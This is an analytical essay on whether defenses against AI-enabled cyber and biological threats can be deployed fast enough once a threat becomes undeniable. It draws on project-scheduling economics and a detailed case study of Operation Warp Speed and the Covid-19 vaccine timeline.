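# Crisis mobilization and how fast defenses can be deployed against AI threats

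## The argument that defenses speed up once a threat is undeniable

Crisis mobilization is the sudden redirection of money, factories, staff and legal authority toward one urgent threat. It matters to AI policy because people disagree about whether defenses against AI threats can be deployed in time. AI systems are getting better at skills that help both attackers and defenders, such as finding flaws in software and working with dangerous pathogens. Governments and companies can restrict access to the most capable systems for a while, but the restrictions are imperfect. Defenses such as patched hospital networks, spare vaccine factories and disease surveillance often take years to deploy. If a dangerous skill spreads in months and the defense against it takes years, people are exposed to the danger until the defense is in place.

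Supporters of the mobilization argument reply that "years" is how long it takes to deploy defenses in calm times. They cite Covid-19 vaccines, wartime factories and Ukraine's drones as cases in which people moved much faster when they faced an undeniable threat, and they expect the same if AI-enabled attacks become impossible to ignore.

### Restrictions leak, and defenses are slow

A developer can keep a model private, share it with a few partners, or train it to refuse dangerous requests. A government can control exports of advanced chips or require a license before release. All of these measures weaken with time, mostly because training gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power for training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the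 same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards built into a model do not solve the problem either, since a small team with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can often remove them cheaply.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, thinks a government can reasonably hope to monitor the frontier, because few companies can afford the largest computing clusters. Keeping a particular ability away from terrorists, such as help with engineering smallpox, is much harder, because that ability gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. With AI, she writes, often only a couple of years pass between when a task needs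 a world-class cluster and when it runs on a gaming chip in a laptop.

Defenses, meanwhile, can be deployed only as fast as institutions can act. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialize. Warheads are an extreme case, but *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes delays in deploying software too. Developers have to test a patch before they ship it, because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities then need skilled people to install and supervise new tools, and training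 those people can take years.

### Adaptation buffers and resilience

Toner proposes using restrictions to gain time rather than to block access permanently. She calls the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability in the best models and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During it, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can extend the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can start it earlier by forecasting a capability before it fully arrives, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps novices. On that basis, Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices create known pathogens. Defenders can use the time for work such as stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and helping infrastructure operators rework their security.

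She does not promise that it will be enough. The buffer may be too short, the changes may be too hard, or several new threats may arrive at once. She also says somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models the public already has much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

A buffer can also be wasted, which Ee and Kraprayoon compare to China's experience with Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out of daily life for two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA vaccines, and few of the vulnerable elderly took them. As a result, ending the controls led to a devastating wave of deaths.

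Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a related view from a more skeptical starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people must first turn a new method into products and then reorganize their work around them. On misuse, they reject *nonproliferation*, meaning policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because it relies on a single barrier that fails if a model's weights leak or a rival trains its own. They prefer *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In practice, this means rewarding people who report software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and using AI to test security at schools and power grids as well as technology companies. Most of these measures help whether or not the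 attacker uses AI.

Their estimate of how much time restrictions can gain comes from a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that the gap between the frontier and what the public can use is "at most a few months, not years," because anyone can download open-weight models or pay for access to the leading companies' systems. They show no calculation for this judgment. Other estimates are a little longer. Ee and Kraprayoon say past trends put open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, cites assessments that China will match the new American cyber models in slightly under a year, if it has not done so already. These figures describe different events (a public download, a rival state's own model), so they do not really conflict. Toner's estimate of a couple of years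 is longer because it is for when the capability will reach a laptop.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that if nonproliferation can gain only a few months, the urgent job is resilience. They expect AI to transform work slowly because organizations adopt new tools slowly, but they grant that an attacker can do harm without going through that process. Defenders usually have to go through it. A hospital that wants an AI tool to find and fix flaws in its network has to buy the tool, test it and train staff while keeping the wards running. On their own theory of how technology spreads, then, the delay falls mainly on defenders, which limits how fast resilience can come.

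Kapoor and Narayanan answer with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software masses of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have beaten humans at finding certain flaws for years. Anyone could download them, and they became core tools for defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than an outsider does. This is decent evidence that a "superhuman" attack tool need not favor attackers for long, but weaker evidence about how quickly defenses can be deployed. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recall a period in the internet's early years when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Axios also reported in its cybersecurity newsletter that finding and exploiting flaws is far easier than patching them.

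The two authors also don't think governments are good at building resilience, which needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. They describe the American record so far as underwhelming. Restricting a handful of AI companies is simpler, because a president can do it alone.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Kapoor and Narayanan want the work to start now. The mobilization argument is more relaxed about the calendar. Its parts turn up in different writers, and put together they look like this:

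1. Past crises cut the deployment times of defenses greatly.
2. The visible threat caused the cut.
3. The same would hold for defenses against AI-enabled harm.
4. AI threats will be visible early enough for a faster deployment to help.

Conclusion: normal lead times overstate how late defenses against AI threats would arrive.

*Deployment time* is the time from the decision to build a defense until it protects most of those who need it. A *visible threat* is one that the people who control money and authority accept as real, which may happen long after specialists notice it.

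Inventing, approving and deploying a defense are separate steps, and a crisis may speed up one without speeding up another. Researchers have invented a vaccine once they have a candidate that works, and a regulator approves it by letting doctors use it, but deployment finishes only when most people at risk have had their doses. Similarly, a developer writes a software patch and engineers check that it breaks nothing, and then thousands of hospitals and water utilities each have to install it. Measuring a response only up to approval makes it look faster than it was for the people who received the defense last.

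**Past crises cut deployment times (premise 1).** The main cases are Operation Warp Speed (the American Covid-19 vaccine program), the conversion of industry to war production between 1940 and 1945, the push to expand arms output since 2022, and the deployment of drones and electronic warfare in Ukraine. The test for each is how long the whole deployment took compared with a fair estimate of the normal time. The sample has a selection bias, since most of these cases are famous because they went fast.

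**The visible threat caused the cut (premise 2).** A crisis can look like the cause of speed that came from years of earlier preparation by researchers and factory owners, so each fast case has to be checked for what already existed when the emergency began. Slow cases matter just as much, because if governments accepted that some dangers were real and still acted slowly, visibility is not sufficient. Bernardi and colleagues mention smoking, where measures to reduce the habit took decades after people widely understood the harm. What Kapoor and Narayanan write about government also suggests that a frightened state may impose restrictions, which need only one signature, without speeding up the slower work of defense.

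**The same would hold for AI (premise 3).** Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives the most ambitious version of this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress that lists nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030. Buterin argues that a world with such efficiency gains could also deploy countermeasures widely, however slowly it does so today. Within that scenario the point is fair, but it helps less if AI speeds up the design of attacks well before it speeds up construction, procurement and staff training. Ee and Kraprayoon draw the analogy more cautiously when they call for an Operation Warp Speed for cyber defense. The response to AI-enabled cyber threats in 2026 is the closest thing to a direct test. Cyber defense differs from vaccination in that water utilities and hospitals run different old machines and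 need different fixes, whereas everyone can get the same vaccine.

**The threat will be visible early enough (premise 4).** Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (November 2023) rejects the common assumption that society would notice AI risks too late or do little about them. Part of his evidence was President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so official attention can lapse. Buterin applies the premise to biology. He doubts that a quietly spreading weapon could reach the world's population undetected if enough viruses were sequenced in real time. He may well be right, but the sequencing network is itself a defense that somebody has to deploy first. The evidence on this premise includes the warnings that the cyber events of 2026 gave to people in authority, and the threats that might give no clear sign before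 serious harm.

### A weak reading and a strong one

People who accept the four premises can mean quite different things by them. On the weak reading, some steps in deploying a defense get shorter once the people in charge accept the threat. This supports a modest form of the conclusion, because a forecaster who uses peacetime lead times will predict that the defense arrives later than it would. It leaves open how large that error is and whether the defense would arrive before the attack.

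On the strong reading of this argument, society can wait for the threat to show itself and then surge. For that to work, the slowest step has to speed up along with the easy ones, the warning has to come early enough, and the surge must not depend on preparations that society skipped while waiting. Suppose a defense normally takes ten years, as the warhead changes at Los Alamos did, and the dangerous capability reaches open-weight models eight months after it is first demonstrated. Builders would have to work fifteen times faster than normal to finish by then, even if they started on the day of the demonstration. If officials spent four of those months deciding that the threat was real, builders would have to work thirty times faster. A software patch that takes a few weeks could easily be finished in time. The hard cases lie in between, such as replacing a hospital's unsupported machines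 or building a vaccine plant.

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan, and Ee and Kraprayoon could all accept the weak reading, but none of them defends the strong one. Toner wants several large projects under way during the buffer, "with a real sense of urgency", and Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience partly by action before harm occurs. If the strong reading is true, a government can put off both restrictions and preparation this year with little harm. If only the weak reading is true, a faster response should reduce the damage from delay, but the months a restriction gains are still worth having.

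## How to measure the time a crisis saves

The strong reading is true only if the slowest step in a deployment speeds up along with the easy ones. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers and economists developed methods for finding that step and calculating the cost of shortening it. They designed these methods for chemical plants and missiles, but the methods also work for vaccines and hospital networks.

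### The critical path

Any large project has jobs that cannot start until others finish. Builders, for example, have to set up the forms before they pour the concrete. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, drew each job as an arrow leading to the jobs that depend on it. The chain of arrows that takes longest from start to finish is the *critical path*, and it sets the earliest possible finishing date. A day lost on that chain delays the whole project by a day. Jobs outside it have slack, so losing a day on one of them may not delay the project.

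For their first full test, the team broke down the construction of a $10 million plant for the chemical company DuPont into 393 jobs, only about a tenth of which were critical. They calculated that the builders could finish two months earlier than planned at no extra cost, and another two months earlier by adding 1% to direct costs. These were computer estimates, and the managers did not use them to run the site. But DuPont's works in Louisville did use the method, and cut the average maintenance shutdown from 125 hours to 93.

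Kelley and Walker thought that a manager under pressure to save four months would usually speed up every job on the site, at much greater expense. Most of the money would go to jobs that were not holding anything up. A shortage of staff can also slow a project. One plan called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to those 8 lengthened the critical path by about a fifth. A national plan to secure hospitals could face a similar shortage of security engineers.

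Each job also has a shortest possible duration at any price, because only so many people fit into the working space. For some jobs, this is the same as the normal duration. A *fixed stage* is a step that money and urgency cannot shorten, such as the wait in a vaccine trial for enough participants to catch the disease. Whether a stage is fixed can depend on the method. Kelley mentioned that a builder can pour ordinary concrete, which sets slowly, or a quick-setting kind, with nothing in between. So a planner who calls a stage fixed should also ask whether a different method would avoid it.

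### Paying for speed

A company can shorten the path by overlapping steps, such as ordering factory equipment while it is still testing the product the factory will make. If the tests force a redesign, it may have to pay for the equipment twice.

A government can also fund several approaches at once, before it knows which will work, and accept that most will turn out to be unnecessary. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, calculated what this costs. Suppose there are ten possible solutions, each with a 20% chance of working and each taking one period to try. Trying all ten together gives an 89% chance of success after one period. Trying them one after another takes ten periods to reach the same chance, but the team can stop at the first success, so on average it pays for only about 4.5 attempts.

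Between these extremes, the expected number of attempts rises more and more steeply as the plan gets shorter. By Scherer's formula, spreading the ten attempts evenly over five periods uses about 5 attempts on average, and spreading them over two periods uses about 6.6. Shortening the plan from ten periods to five therefore adds only half an attempt, while shortening it from two periods to one adds more than three.

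How much it is worth spending to finish sooner depends on the losses a delay would cause. Scherer's rule is to keep shortening the schedule until saving one more period costs as much as finishing a period earlier would gain. This explains much of what happens in a crisis. The technology may be the same as a year before, but each month of delay now causes far greater losses, so spending that looked wasteful becomes sensible.

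*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He had a point, since a longer project has to cover its overheads for longer. In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson gave an example of a fighter aircraft project in which speed added no cost. With one prototype, the whole project was expected to take 58 months and cost $90 million. With two rival prototypes, the expected figures fell to 50.8 months and $88 million, because the second prototype reduced the risk of being stuck with a bad design.

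Scherer replied that Nelson had left out a cheaper but slower option. The Air Force could build one prototype, drop it if it proved poor, and then try another. With up to three tries, the expected cost fell to $80.4 million and the expected time rose to 65.7 months. So there was a tradeoff between time and cost, although a badly planned project may be able to save some time at no extra cost. In Nelson's example, building more prototypes also can't cut the total time below 40 months, because every design needs 20 months for the prototype and at least 20 more for full development.

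Repetition also makes work faster. Studies of aircraft assembly found that the fourth plane needed only 80% as much direct labor as the second, as Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, reported. The general pattern is *Wright's law*, after Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936: unit cost falls by a constant share with each doubling of cumulative output. As a formula, the cost after output has grown from z₀ to z is

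c = c₀ × (z/z₀)^(−α)

Here c₀ is the starting cost and α measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of experience cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in such technologies, defines as the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 20%, α is about 0.32, and the 1,024th unit costs about 11% as much as the first.

Wright's law describes how cost falls as production grows, but the same learning can also save time when labor is the bottleneck, because workers who need fewer hours per unit finish more units each month. This helps with products made repeatedly, such as the Liberty ships, the standard American cargo vessels of the Second World War. It helps less at water utilities, where engineers need a different fix each time and so are always building something close to a first unit.

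It is also hard to know how much of the saving comes from experience. Costs may fall because of technical progress elsewhere, and lower prices attract more buyers, so output can grow because costs fell. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American production in the Second World War, when military needs rather than prices largely drove demand. It attributes about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time, with large differences between products. Crediting a surge in output with the whole fall would therefore, on average, roughly double its estimated effect.

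### The part that money cannot shorten

A simple formula puts the fixed stages together with the work that money can speed up:

T = F + S/k

T is the deployment time, F is the total length of the fixed stages, S is the normal length of the remaining work, and k is how many times faster that work goes in a crisis. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the fixed stages take 20 months and the rest normally takes 40, so the defense normally takes 60 months to deploy.

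| Speed-up of the shortenable work (k) | Deployment time (T) | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 60 months | 1 |
| 2 | 40 months | 1.5 |
| 4 | 30 months | 2 |
| 10 | 24 months | 2.5 |
| 100 | 20.4 months | 2.9 |

The *compression factor* is the normal deployment time divided by the time achieved in the crisis. If a defense normally takes 60 months to deploy and 20 of those months can't be shortened, doing the rest of the work ten times faster cuts the total to 24 months, a compression factor of 2.5. Another tenfold speedup would save less than four more months, and no amount of spending would bring the total below 20 months.

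Historians can usually observe the two totals, 60 months and 24, but not F and k. The same totals would result if there were no fixed stages and everyone simply worked 2.5 times faster. Doubling the speed again in the next crisis would cut the time to 12 months if there were no fixed stages, but only to 22 if fixed stages took 20 months. A compression factor from one crisis therefore cannot be applied to another defense until someone has worked out which steps sped up.

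The formula also applies to the earlier example of a ten-year project that must finish within the eight months a capability takes to spread. Working fifteen times faster would be enough only if every part of the project could speed up that much. If some stages took a fixed nine months, the project would miss the deadline however fast the rest went.

The formula is optimistic in that it treats the project as a single chain of steps. As the builders shorten that chain, another may become the longest, and they then have to shorten that one too. Kelley and Walker found this in their schedules, where more and more jobs became critical as the finishing date moved earlier.

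### Arriving in time

A defense can arrive much faster than normal and still be too late. It arrives in time if

recognition lag + T ≤ warning time + delay from restrictions

The *recognition lag* is the time between the first clear sign of a threat and the decision to mobilize against it. The *warning time* is the time between that first sign and serious harm at scale, if nobody restricts dangerous capabilities. Such restrictions add months to the time available to deploy defenses.

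Suppose officials take 4 months to decide, and the defense then takes 24 months, as in the example above. The defense is ready 28 months after the first sign. If the warning time is 12 months and restrictions add 6, the harm comes 18 months after that sign. The defense is 10 months late, even though people did the shortenable work ten times faster than normal.

Even with an unlimited budget, the deployment would take 20 months and the defense would be 6 months late. If officials also decided on the first day, it would still be 2 months late. Restrictions alone could close the gap, but they would have to add 16 months instead of 6.

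*Prior work*, meaning research, factories, stockpiles, staff and legal powers that exist before the crisis, can do better. Suppose it removes 10 months of the fixed stages. The deployment then takes 10 + 4 = 14 months, and the defense is ready after 18 months, just in time. Doing ten months of the shortenable work in advance would have saved only one month, because the crisis would have shortened that work to one month anyway. Preparation is most valuable for the steps that a surge cannot speed up, although some of those steps, such as an infection trial for a new disease, cannot start until the threat exists.

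A defense that is "just in time" has no slack, so one late delivery on the critical path would make it late. The test is also stricter than real life in one way, because the hospitals or people who get the defense first are safe before the deployment is complete. A defense that is 10 months late leaves many people, but not everyone, exposed for those 10 months.

The four quantities can also affect one another. Restrictions might lengthen the recognition lag if they make officials feel safe, or shorten it if a developer's decision to hold back a model convinces officials that the danger is real. The arithmetic cannot show which effect is more likely.

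### Two measurement errors

Starting the clock at the crisis can leave out work done beforehand. Kelley and Walker began their analysis of a chemical plant when the company authorized construction, and by then about 30% of the design was already complete. That was a sensible choice for testing a scheduling method, but it would give the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know how long it takes to build a plant from nothing. Similarly, the 93 hours for shutdowns at Louisville were counted from when the plant stopped, which leaves out the time the staff had spent preparing the library of schedules they chose from.

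In a crisis, the same mistake leads people to credit the response with time that earlier preparation saved. In the example where preparation removed 10 months of fixed stages, an observer who starts the clock at the decision to mobilize sees 14 months, compares that with the normal 60, and gets a compression factor of 4.3. Most of that speedup is real, but the crisis response itself only shortened the remaining 50 months of work to 14, a factor of 3.6. The larger danger is that a country without the prior work will copy the plan and expect to finish in 14 months, when it would need 24.

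Lafond and colleagues faced the same problem in their wartime data. Many products had been in production before the records began, so the researchers estimated how much experience the manufacturers already had. Studies of crisis deployments need a similar correction. They should either count the earlier work in both the normal and crisis times or leave it out of both.

The normal time can also be wrong. At the chemical plant, two of the four months of savings that Kelley and Walker found came at no cost. They attributed this to rough estimates and padding in the original schedule. If a crisis forces managers to remove padding, the time they save is real, but they could have saved it without a crisis. Scherer pointed out in 1966 that nobody can run the same research project twice, once slowly and once in a hurry, so the time it would have taken otherwise is always an estimate.

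**Counting only crises that ended well.** Scherer's examples of funding several approaches at once include Thomas Edison's 1,600 lamp filaments, DuPont's search for nylon and the rival methods of producing material for the atomic bomb. He writes that there is no systematic evidence on how widely people use the strategy, but he sees reason to think the best-known cases are not unusual. Although these cases may be typical in how researchers organized the work, they cannot show how often such efforts succeed, because famous efforts are mostly successful ones. In Scherer's example with ten approaches, 11% of projects fail even after trying all ten.

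Leaving out the slow cases can greatly exaggerate the time a crisis saves. Suppose governments mobilize against ten threats, and each defense would normally take 60 months. Five arrive in 24 months and five take the full 60. The average is 42 months, a compression factor of 1.4. If historians write only about the five fast ones, the factor appears to be 2.5. Programs that never finish distort the average even more, because they have no completion date to include.

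Luck can also make a crisis seem to save more time than it did. A team that tries Scherer's ten approaches one at a time, with no extra money, has a one-in-five chance that the first will work. If that happens during a crisis, the speed will seem to come from the urgency. Fast cases are also more likely to be ones where the fixed stages happened to be short, so a forecaster who relies on them will tend to underestimate the wait next time.

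## Operation Warp Speed and the Covid-19 vaccines

The American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines is the best-known case of a defense arriving quickly. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimates that developing a vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer. In 2020, two vaccines reached the public within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US health and defense departments, paid for much of this work and managed the supply of doses.

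### From the genome to mass vaccination

Scientists in China published the SARS-CoV-2 genome on 10 January 2020, according to *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*, though other accounts give 11 January. Moderna, a Massachusetts company that had never sold a product, worked with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on a vaccine they could design from the genetic sequence alone. They settled the design on 13 January, and the first volunteer received a dose 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

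| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Scientists publish the genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the NIH settle their design | 3 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| 15 May | Government announces Operation Warp Speed | 126 |
| 27 July | Moderna begins its phase 3 trial | 199 |
| 11 December | Regulators authorize Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use | 336 |
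| 14 December | First Americans outside the trials receive doses | 339 |
| 27 March 2021 | About 50 million Americans are fully vaccinated | 442 |
| 25 May 2021 | Half of American adults are fully vaccinated | 501 |
| 23 August 2021 | Regulators grant Pfizer's vaccine a full license | 591 |

Normally, researchers look for a candidate vaccine and test it in cells and animals. A phase 1 trial then checks its safety in fewer than a hundred volunteers, phase 2 tests it in up to a few hundred, and phase 3 measures whether it prevents disease in a much larger group. Large-scale production and a license from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) come last.

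Moderna took 340 days to go from a finished vaccine design to emergency authorization on 18 December 2020. It spent the first 63 days reaching the first volunteer, the next 133 reaching phase 3, and the last 144 on phase 3 and the FDA's review. Vaccinating half of American adults took 162 days from the first public dose, longer than any of those stages. Measuring only the time to authorization leaves out about a third of the time that most adults waited for protection.

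In February 2020, Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, forecast a usable vaccine in 12 to 18 months. Many people doubted him, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan thought the timeline unlikely, if not impossible. Fauci's forecast turned out to be slightly cautious. But his own institute was helping to design Moderna's vaccine, so he knew how much was already in place, which he could not have learned from the average timeline for past vaccines.

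### Steps that overlapped

Vaccine companies usually finish one stage before they pay for the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that two companies said they do this partly to limit financial risk. So companies choose to spend some of the normal ten years to save money, which is the tradeoff Scherer described.

In 2020, vaccine companies shortened or overlapped steps they would normally complete in sequence. One company that might normally take six months to review phase 2 data before starting phase 3 took three weeks. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. At least half of the companies began human trials without completing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on data from other vaccines made with the same *platform*, a technology used to produce many different vaccines. One company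 had already done more than ten animal toxicology studies on its platform and saw no need for new ones.

Moving fast had drawbacks besides the expense. To save time, one company did not look for the smallest effective dose, and accepted that people might get more vaccine than they needed. When manufacturing is the bottleneck, larger doses mean that each batch protects fewer people, which can cancel out some of the time saved in the trial.

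Manufacturing was the most expensive step to overlap with the trials. A company that waits for trial results before producing at scale won't have a large supply ready when its vaccine is proven. The government took on much of the risk of starting early, knowing it might pay for vaccines that never worked. By January 2021, five of the six companies in the program had started large-scale production, although the FDA had authorized only two of the vaccines.

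Officials also used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. They needed it because one vaccine factory was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. By December 2020, officials had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), officials reported by the spring that the ratings, which do not increase the supply of glass vials or chemicals, were beginning to crowd out producers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine.

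The military mostly supplied skilled people and contracting power. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and defense officials asked for 16 staff to do quality control at two plants that couldn't hire quickly enough. *Maintaining Warp Speed* reports that each vaccine had its own leader who could release money, which companies preferred to the scattered offices that normally handle such work. According to officials cited in GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), regular access to senior leaders took months off the normal time for processing contracts. But the office awarding the contracts was short of staff, and it didn't get approval for about 75 extra people until around May 2021, when nearly half of American adults were vaccinated.

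### Waits that money could not remove

Moderna enrolled 30,000 people in its phase 3 trial and gave half of them a placebo. The researchers then had to wait for participants to catch Covid-19, because they could judge the vaccine only by comparing the number of cases in the two groups.

This wait depends heavily on how fast the virus is spreading. Suppose researchers need 150 cases, and the vaccine works well enough that nearly all of them come from the 15,000 people on placebo. The wait is two months if one placebo recipient in 200 falls ill each month, and twenty months if one in 2,000 does. More money helps a little, since a trial twice as large collects cases twice as fast, but organizers have to recruit and monitor the extra people. In late 2020, infections were rising steeply in the United States, and Moderna's final analysis in November counted 196 cases, 185 of them on placebo. Some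 of the program's speed therefore came from the country's failure to control the virus. In the spring of 2020, some people had worried that successful control would make a vaccine hard to test.

A larger trial does not shorten safety follow-up. Moderna gave its two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA based its decision on about two months of monitoring after the second dose for the typical participant. So at least 88 of the 144 days between the start of phase 3 and authorization were waiting time.

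The FDA had already shortened this wait as far as it was willing to. It typically expects at least six months of follow-up after the last dose for a full license, but it accepted two months for emergency use. Most side effects appear within about six weeks. The government saved those four months by accepting less evidence, which it could have done without spending anything. This was reasonable while thousands of people were dying each week, but it would be much harder to justify for a defense against a threat that had not yet hurt anyone.

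In March 2020, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed replacing phase 3 with a *challenge trial*, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. This would have removed the wait for natural infections, and they expected it to save months. The first vaccines went through ordinary phase 3 trials instead. Even with a challenge trial, developers would have needed safety data from thousands of people, because a small group of volunteers cannot reveal rare side effects.

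### Six candidates and about $30 billion

Warp Speed funded several approaches at once, which is consistent with Scherer's calculations for cases where delay is very harmful. Officials considered four vaccine platforms and chose six candidates from three of them. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that cells use to make a viral protein. Viral-vector vaccines deliver the instructions inside a harmless virus. Protein vaccines contain the finished protein, and of the three platforms, GAO classed only this one as already proven in licensed vaccines.

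| Candidate | Platform | First production award | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorized 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1 billion | Authorized 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Not authorized by January 2022 |
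| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorized July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Not authorized by January 2022 |

Each award was for an initial 100 million doses. The government also funded a vaccine from Merck and the nonprofit IAVI with a small contract, worth about $38 million according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). Merck dropped the vaccine in January 2021 after weak early results.

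The two protein vaccines came late. If the government had backed only this proven technology, Americans might have waited until 2022 for a vaccine. Unlike the attempts in Scherer's example, the six candidates were not independent. They shared three platforms, and both mRNA vaccines succeeded within a week of each other, so the six gave less protection against failure than six unrelated candidates would have.

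The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021 and at least $29.8 billion by the end of that September, as it bought more doses. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* estimates that developing and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion worldwide, and that the first year of vaccination saved 353 million years of life. That is about $225 per year of life saved. The number of years saved comes from a model, but even if it were ten times too high, the cost would still be only about $2,250 per year of life saved.

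### Doses promised and doses delivered

The program aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. It met the date for the first doses, but full supply took longer. By 31 January, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to provide by the end of March.

Production then grew quickly. Releases averaged 8 million doses a week until mid-February and 24 million a week from late February to late March. By 29 March, the total had reached 226 million, including Janssen's single-dose vaccine. Contracts grew even faster. By 1 April, the government had ordered 1.2 billion doses, and companies had released less than a fifth of them.

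Starting production early is why any doses were available in December, but it could not make up for a lack of factories. Before the pandemic, most of the world's vaccine capacity was already in use, and too few plants could put finished vaccine into sterile vials. Companies also had trouble finding managers who knew how to run such plants.

Vaccinating people, the last step, was slow for more ordinary reasons. By 27 March 2021, health workers had given 147.8 million of the 180.6 million doses distributed, or about 82%, and roughly 19% of adults were fully vaccinated. State officials often did not know how many doses were coming or when. Clinics had to hire and train vaccinators while treating Covid-19 patients. Pfizer's vaccine needed ultra-cold freezers for long storage and came in lots of 1,170 doses, so some states had to divide shipments before sending them to rural areas. GAO had asked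 for a documented national distribution plan in September 2020, three months before the first doses. The United States was among the best supplied countries, and many poorer ones waited much longer.

### Work done before 2020

Researchers had done much of the slowest work before Covid-19 appeared. *How Did We Get Here* traces the mRNA vaccines back to the discovery of mRNA in 1961, and French scientists made the first experimental mRNA vaccines in 1993. Raw mRNA breaks down quickly, so the vaccines also depended on decades of research into stabilizing it and wrapping it in tiny particles of fat, as *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* describes.

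Moderna and BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, had each spent about ten years on research without bringing a product to market, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*. In 2013, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to work on its platform. According to *The 2020 Pandemic*, Moderna had tried the technology against several viruses by 2020, including Zika and a strain of bird flu.

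Earlier research had also identified the target. Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. The antibodies that best block infection recognize its initial shape, but the protein is unstable and tends to lose that shape. *mRNA vaccines* explains that changing two of the spike's amino acids, at positions 986 and 987 in the new virus, holds it in the right shape. Researchers at the NIH and two universities had worked this out by 2017 on the spike of MERS, a related coronavirus. Moderna's scientists could design their vaccine in days because they only had to apply a known fix to a new sequence.

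The trial sites also existed already. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes how the network that ran the American phase 3 trials went from an idea in April 2020 to a working unit in May. Its organizers built it largely from networks that the NIH had funded for years to test HIV vaccines and treatments.

The US Army developed its own vaccine without some of this preparation. The Army recognized the threat, and its scientists worked under the same pressure as other developers, but they had no commercial partner lined up to manufacture at scale. *Cross-Cutting Lessons Learned During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that one production run failed and that manufacturing and trials fell behind.

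The compression factor depends on how much of this history counts as development time. These figures use GAO's ten years (120 months) as the normal time.

| Start of clock | End of clock | Months | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, January 2020 | Pfizer's emergency authorization | 11 | 10.9 |
| Genome, January 2020 | Half of US adults vaccinated | 16.5 | 7.3 |
| Genome, January 2020 | Pfizer's full license | 19.4 | 6.2 |
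| Moderna's DARPA award, October 2013 | Moderna's emergency authorization | 86 | 1.4 |
| Discovery of mRNA, 1961 | Moderna's emergency authorization | about 710 | 0.2 |

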